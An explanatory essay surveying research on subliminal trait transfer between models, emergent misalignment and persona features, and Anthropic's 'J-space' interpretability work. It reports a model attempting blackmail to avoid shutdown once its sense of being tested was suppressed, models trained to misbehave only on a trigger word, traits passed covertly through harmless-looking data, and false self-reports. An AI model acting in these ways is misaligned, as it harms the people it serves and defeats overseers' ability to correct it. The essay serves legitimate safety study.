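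Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another even when the numbers mean nothing to people. They reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. They called it subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

- A system prompt, which is a standing instruction to a model, tells the "teacher" that it loves owls.
- The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
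- A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
- A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, learns from the remaining lists. The researchers then ask for its favourite animal.

According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the students named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without such training. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or simple mathematics. A student can also become misaligned from a misaligned teacher's harmless-looking answers.

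What a student learns from the same data can depend on which model it started as. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been instructed to love cats. A student that started as the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student from Meta's Llama family did so in only a few percent, though it had never named cats in 1,000 answers before training. If the sequences had contained a hidden message about cats that any model could read, the Llama student should have learned it about as well as the Qwen student. By contrast, the image classifiers learned from faint alterations whose patterns carried over between quite different networks.

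### Why imitation can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the role of the shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, θ₀. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent towards the trait, which changes its parameters by Δ. This also changes its outputs on unrelated inputs, such as requests for numbers, by about JΔ. Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The student then takes one small step to bring its own outputs on those inputs closer to the teacher's:

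student's step = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

To see whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's, we multiply the two together:

Δ · (student's step) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's step strengthened the trait, so any overlap with that step strengthens the trait in the student too, whatever the inputs are about.

For example, suppose a network has only two parameters, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls is θ₁ − θ₂, and its output when asked for a number is 2θ₁ + θ₂. A training step towards owls changes the teacher's parameters to 0.1 and −0.1, which raises its liking for owls to 0.2 and its output to 0.1. The student is trained only to match that output. Its training increases θ₁ twice as much as θ₂, because θ₁ has twice the effect on the output. When the student's output reaches 0.1, its parameters are 0.04 and 0.02, so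 its liking for owls is 0.02. If the student's liking for owls were θ₂ − θ₁ instead, the same training would have produced a slight dislike.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which doesn't guarantee that a student keeps moving in the right direction over many steps or after the teacher has moved far from its starting point. The student in the proof also matches the teacher's outputs exactly, while a real student sees only the numbers the teacher wrote. In the owl experiment, the trait comes from an instruction, so the teacher's parameters haven't changed. The theorem also shows only that the effect isn't negative, so it could be too small to notice. Cloud told IBM, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, "We don't know exactly how it works".

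### When the preference disappears

Other researchers soon confirmed the basic result in open models, but it proved to be delicate. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the method of fine-tuning. LoRA is a cheap method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small addition to them. Each table of parameters W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are narrow tables, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent changes the addition can make. In a small Qwen model, a liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. A liking for dolphins didn't pass on at any rank. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the effect vanished.

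The effect also depended on the system prompt, even though the prompt contained nothing about animals. The table shows how often rank-32 students mentioned wolves when their teacher had a preference for wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
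| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Nief and colleagues then switched on the trained addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt. This produced most of the effect for cats and eagles. When the addition was on everywhere except at that word, the effect largely disappeared. The student had apparently learned to associate the preference with a name that appeared in every training example. Students often named the wolverine instead of the wolf, and the scoring program missed these answers because it looked only for the word "wolf".

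*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no effect in three open models when all the parameters were trainable. It also found none with plain gradient descent, the procedure in the theorem. The effect did appear reliably with Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter. So the theorem shows that such transfer is possible, but something else must make it strong enough to see. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same limits apply to the GPT models, which gave the strongest results, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

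Even if the effect is an artifact, it could still be harmful, because many developers use LoRA and test a model with the same system prompt they trained it with. The effect may also extend beyond simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count the letters in words wrote answers to general instructions. A student trained on these answers got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the original model's 26.6% accuracy.

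### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

When reading the training examples doesn't explain what a model learned, researchers can look at what changed inside it, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first produced misaligned versions of GPT-4o by training it on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

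Then they split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which had learned 2.1 million of them from part of GPT-4o's original training text. They gave the same 44 questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated for each feature

change = (average activation after) − (average activation before)

They ranked the features by this change and examined the top 1,000. A feature might rise without affecting the answers, so they tested each one by steering. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, then kept the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

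The researchers looked at the texts that most activated these ten features to find out what each one stood for. The strongest feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the toxic persona feature made it give misaligned answers, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models made their answers much less harmful. The feature therefore causally affects how misaligned the answers are.

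Wang and his co-authors propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens such a character because this makes the bad advice more probable, but the character also gives bad advice about everything else. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, although it gives the model only a score for each answer and no example to copy. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already had a suitable character to draw on. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

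This comparison gave the researchers information they couldn't have got by reading the training set, which contained flawed code or wrong advice but nothing about villains. The features also gave an earlier warning than the test questions did. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad and the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

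However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had questions that revealed it. They also compared two versions of a model separated by only a short period of training, so most features kept roughly the same meaning. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning examples, without the revealing questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator who didn't know about the misalignment would have had to pick them out of that list and guess that they were important. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) makes the comparison more precise by adding a second model fine-tuned on harmless examples from the same field, so that features that rise only because the subject is medicine cancel out.

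### Does the model infer a character?

With hindsight, emergent misalignment seems quite human. If a colleague secretly put security holes in other people's programs, we would suspect him of being dishonest in other ways too, unless he was preparing a class on security. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives a similar explanation, in which a model infers the malicious intention behind its training examples and generalises it to other contexts.

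A referee for *Nature* objected that this explanation attributes human thought to the model without enough evidence. In the teaching control, the mention of a class might act as a strong harmless cue that outweighs the effect of the code. Betley and colleagues replied that the features found at OpenAI represent particular kinds of character and not just negative words. Those features are good evidence that something like a character is involved, but not that the model reasons about anyone's intentions. Training could lower the loss by strengthening a villain's features, without the model inferring why the code is insecure.

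Harmless examples can also lead to misaligned answers, which is harder to explain by an inferred motive. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, with no malicious content, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. The paper compares this with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. Both rates are far below those of GPT-4.1, so malicious examples may still have an additional effect in larger models.

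Researchers have proposed other explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, though this doesn't easily explain why it also appears in models that never had such training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep answering questionnaires differently for each character. If the assistant still became malicious, this damage couldn't be the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), however, reports finding the relevant directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, as we would expect if the OpenAI account were right.

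Subliminal learning has no obvious human counterpart. People pick up attitudes from each other without noticing, but they do so through tone, expression or choice of words, which an observer could point out. They don't start to like owls by copying random numbers written by someone who likes owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. The student has to share the teacher's internal connections between a preference and particular digits, and two people don't have such connections in common.

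### Whether anyone saw it coming

Betley and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted emergent misalignment. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports second-hand that AI safety experts failed to predict it in a survey registered before the experiments. The sceptical referee thought the result unsurprising because earlier research had found a single direction in language models that controls whether they refuse requests. Betley and colleagues answered that refusing harmful users and harming ordinary ones are different behaviours, as their jailbroken control shows.

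That reply seems right to us, and the referee's argument came after the result. The idea that the model takes on a character is also easier to accept now than it would have been to use for a prediction beforehand. Someone reasoning from human behaviour could equally have predicted that the model would become a careless programmer and remain polite. For subliminal learning, the theorem gives a reason to expect some transfer between copies of a model, but it doesn't predict which animal preferences will transfer or why the name in the system prompt should matter.

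### Safeguards and their limits

The misalignment in GPT-4o was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% after the same number of steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health examples had reduced the wider misbehaviour more than they reduced the insecure coding.

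*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such quick cures. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. OpenAI's result came from a different model and different data, so length may not explain it, but a developer should check for this effect.

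Tests run after training can miss misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Testers should therefore include questions in the same format as the training examples and with the same system prompt.

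OpenAI's automatic checks on its fine-tuning service failed to recognise the insecure code as malicious, according to the peer review file. A better filter for meaning wouldn't stop subliminal learning, because the numbers have no suspicious meaning to find. Developers can instead record which model wrote their training data, and avoid training a model on the output of a copy that might have an unwanted trait. Using a student model from another family weakens the transfer through numbers, but "Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning" cites work in which ordinary text passed traits between families. Rewording the data can also destroy the signal, though paraphrasing code or mathematics risks introducing errors. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues also recommend monitoring what happens inside a model.

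## Where human-like structure has been found in language models

Language models resemble people in some ways, even though many expectations about them have failed. The features behind GPT-4o's misalignment represented familiar kinds of character, and vision networks fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity also improved at other tasks. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more detailed resemblance in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested predictions from a theory of human consciousness on the company's Claude models, and many of the predictions held.

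### The theory they borrowed

People reading a sentence can usually say what it is about, but not how they worked out its grammar. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars first proposed, offers an explanation. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so pieces of information have to compete to enter it.

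The theory describes what accessible information does. Philosophers disagree about whether that also explains subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. They looked for representations in Claude with five properties:

- The model can report them.
- It can call them to mind when told to.
- It uses them for the unspoken steps of its reasoning.
- Many different operations can use the same one.
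- Routine processing carries on without them.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

The researchers started from the first property. For each layer, they calculated a Jacobian, like the one in the proof about subliminal learning. This one records how strongly the network's final activations depend on the activations at that layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

h(t) is the list of activations at position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages. Multiplying h by J, and then by the table the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. In a single passage, activations may promote a word for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging picks out the words that those activations tend to make more likely in general, at the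 same position or later.

The lens gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The researchers call combinations of this few directions the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

To test whether a concept matters, the researchers swap it for another. Suppose the activations contain 3 units of the direction for "spider" and 0.2 units of the direction for "ant". The swap exchanges these amounts and leaves the rest alone:

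new h = h − 2.8 v(spider) + 2.8 v(ant)

### What changed after a swap

The lens selects words the model is ready to say, so a link with what the model reports is expected. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped "soccer" for "rugby", the model said "rugby". The method does not guarantee the other four properties.

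Claude could also think about one thing while writing another. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens showed "nine" partway through the word "crookedly", and then "seven" in later layers. When they told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it, just as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

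To test reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the middle step produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which is evidence against the explanation that the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8".

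To check whether a direction outside the J-space would work just as well, the researchers found each concept's representation without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They swapped each part separately, then swapped the remainder again while holding the concept's J-space activity at its normal values. In the table, a swap succeeds on a report if the new item is among the model's five most likely answers, and on a two-step question if the new answer is the most likely one.

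| | Share of variation inside J-space | Swap inside part | Swap remainder | Swap remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

A small part of each representation therefore has most of the effect, and the remainder seems to work mainly by way of the J-space.

The evidence for flexible use is more mixed. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its concept of a number doesn't match the direction for the number's name.

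The fifth property produced the most striking results. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representations. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, Claude broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and replacing those in the forties with those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

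The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position over a range of layers. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected how well the model classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. Anthropic describes the model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a broader claim than tests on fourteen tasks can support.

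These results suggest a possible reason for the model's false account of its addition. If the J-space contains only part of the model's processing, the model may be unable to report the rest. Nobody has yet used the lens to show that this is what happened with addition. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues, points out that people also invent explanations for what they do. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people can fail to notice that they didn't get what they chose.

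### What the study doesn't establish

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that a language model has the brain's architecture. They found no clearly separate processors feeding the workspace. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals round in loops, whereas a transformer passes each word through its layers once. A transformer can also use attention to look back at earlier text, so it has less need to keep information active.

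The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists, and it doesn't show how the concepts are connected.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory and so have a stake in it, call the result a landmark, but they wanted more evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The Anthropic group then gave the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled on one country or the other. The group also tested capacity with lists of unrelated words. It found about six of the words in the J-space at a time across all layers, but only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache put human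 working memory at three or four items and say it is unclear whether the two limits are alike.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of Claude's representations are especially accessible, but doubt that this amounts to a workspace. Concepts used in arithmetic and concepts used in stories might each be accessible through separate mechanisms, with little influence on each other. The lens could pick out both, because it detects anything that tends to affect later words. To show that there is a single workspace, researchers would have to find shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what its contents affect. The Anthropic group found some attention components that preferentially pass on J-space content, which the commentators consider suggestive but inconclusive. The group doesn't yet know how information gets into J-space.

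Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition on a circle and now heads a team at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reports replicating the core claims, but several results were weaker. Swapping words in verbal reports had only a small effect. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks the cause could be his team's mistakes or the less capable model. The most detailed findings therefore rest on one company's study of its own models.

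These findings don't settle whether Claude has experiences. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude described its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language, but its description of an imagined person opening a letter changed in the same way. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* concludes that the study demonstrates neither subjective experience nor its absence.

### Whether different networks converge

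A workspace may be a good solution to a common problem rather than a peculiarity of humans. Nanda argues that any network that reasons in several steps has to store intermediate results, and that with a shared format, each later step doesn't need its own. If the task favours certain solutions, networks that are otherwise very different should arrive at similar ones.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whether the networks learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

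It is impossible to compare two networks' activations number by number, because component 41 in one has nothing to do with component 41 in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. They gave photographs to a vision network and the matching captions to a language model, and for each item found the k nearest neighbours in each network's activations. Then

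alignment = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Suppose k = 2. The vision network places a photograph of a cat closest to photographs of a dog and a lion, and the language model places the cat's caption closest to the captions for a dog and a saucer of milk. One of the two neighbours is the same, so the cat scores 0.5.

Vision networks that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than those that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision networks. Huh and colleagues suggest that a network that has to do more tasks has fewer possible solutions, and that larger networks are better at finding them. But the highest score between language and vision was about 0.16, meaning fewer than two of ten neighbours matched. With about a thousand items, chance would give roughly 0.01. Huh and colleagues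 left open whether the gap between the highest score and a perfect match was noise or a real difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity scores with another network even if the two have no more in common. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the items. Most of the convergence then disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. Even that agreement may be coarse, because it depends on the collection. Among a thousand assorted photographs, the closest match to a beagle may be any other dog. Among millions, the closest match would have to be another beagle, and it might be a different beagle for each network.

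Networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Different image classifiers, for example, learn some of the same fragile patterns that people can't see. Networks may converge because they learned from similar data or because their designers made similar choices. Showing that they have converged on human concepts requires a separate comparison with human judgements.

### Two mechanisms for one fact about bananas

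A model that groups things as people do may still not hold beliefs as a person does. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Anthropic researchers had studied how Claude handles the fact that bananas are yellow. They found that one mechanism supplied the colour of bananas and another dealt with whether the statement "bananas are yellow" is true.

We would expect a person to use a single belief to answer whether bananas are yellow and whether the statement "bananas are yellow" is true. If she said yes to the first and no to the second, we would suspect a joke, a lie or a misunderstanding. A model that uses a different mechanism for each question could contradict itself without any of these. Josh Batson of Anthropic compared it to a book that recommends one food on page five and another on page 17, where it makes little sense to ask which is the book's real view.

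The finding doesn't show that Claude usually contradicts itself, since training rewards both mechanisms for giving the right answer. People's knowledge isn't perfectly unified either, and someone may recognise a name she couldn't recall a minute earlier. The swap from France to China shows that several kinds of answer can depend on one representation. A model may therefore resemble a single consistent believer more on some topics than on others, and a developer who corrects a fact in a model should check that the correction holds for both kinds of question.

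### Beliefs, desires and behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether to use words like "belief" for what they find inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise a common way of justifying such words, in which a researcher lists the features of a belief, finds an internal state that has them, and concludes that the state is a belief. On one such list, a belief should usually be true, fit with other beliefs, occur across different subjects, and guide behaviour.

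Friedman and Duede object that other states also meet these conditions. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. Like a belief, her acceptance guides what she does and has to be reasonably coherent, but it responds to what is at stake as well as to evidence. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones can't detect this difference. It may not even be tracking truth, since "widely believed by experts" would produce nearly the same labels. One early truth probe failed when other researchers tested it on sentences containing "not", although later studies found representations of truth that generalise better.

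They conclude that researchers should start by observing a model's behaviour across many realistic situations, and study its internals as part of that work. Otherwise, they argue, the mapping from internal features to beliefs and desires is too fragile to guide decisions about when to trust the model.

Researchers who use psychological terms more freely can reply that they treat these terms as hypotheses that an intervention can refute. They can also point out that behaviour may not reveal everything that matters. In one safety test, Claude read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180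 trials. Someone who saw only the model's behaviour in the original test would have thought it safer than it was.

Friedman and Duede could answer that this evidence is also behavioural, since the word "fake" in a list means little until researchers see what the model does without it. Nanda raises a simpler possible explanation for the intervention's effect. Removing those directions may only have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects that some of the effect is real. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Friedman and Duede want internal methods tied to behaviour, and the researchers they criticise already test internal findings by changing behaviour.

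### Telling a useful analogy from a misleading one

A human analogy is useful if it correctly predicts what a system will do in a new situation, or after an intervention, when a plainer description would not. Researchers should write down what the analogy and the plainer description each predict before running the test, along with the result that would count against the analogy.

If the direction for "Spanish" only made the model say "Spanish", that would explain why the swap in the Spanish passage changed the name of the language, but not why it changed the author and left the model writing in Spanish. The workspace analogy predicted all three results. But Nanda's description of a shared store for intermediate results predicts them nearly as well, so they support the word "workspace" better than the word "conscious". The sudden choice between two blended countries is a more distinctive prediction,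 although earlier work had already found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of networks.

Another prediction was that, if the model reasons with things it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to answer requests for reflection with ethical principles, then tested it without asking it to reflect. Its dishonesty score in a test about admitting to invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but rose to 0.22 when they removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection. Nanda liked the experiment but thought that several other theories could have inspired it, so its success gives little reason to prefer this one.

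The analogy is weakest where the lens seems to reveal a feeling. After researchers told the model not to think about something, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, and the unwanted concept nearly always appeared too. The word could reflect annoyance at having failed, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction itself might produce it. They could test this by keeping the instruction the same and comparing trials in which the concept appears in the lens with trials in which it doesn't. If "damn" is equally common in both, the model isn't reacting to failure.

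The same approach could separate belief from acceptance. A tester would choose a claim that the model treats as true, such as that a mushroom is edible, and vary the evidence and the stakes separately. If the model believes the claim, new evidence should change the internal state behind its answers. Mentioning that a child will eat the mushroom should not change that state, even if it makes the model's advice more cautious. The tester would then alter the state directly and ask whether the mushroom is edible, whether the statement "the mushroom is edible" is true, and what to cook for dinner. If only one answer changes, the state should not be called a belief.
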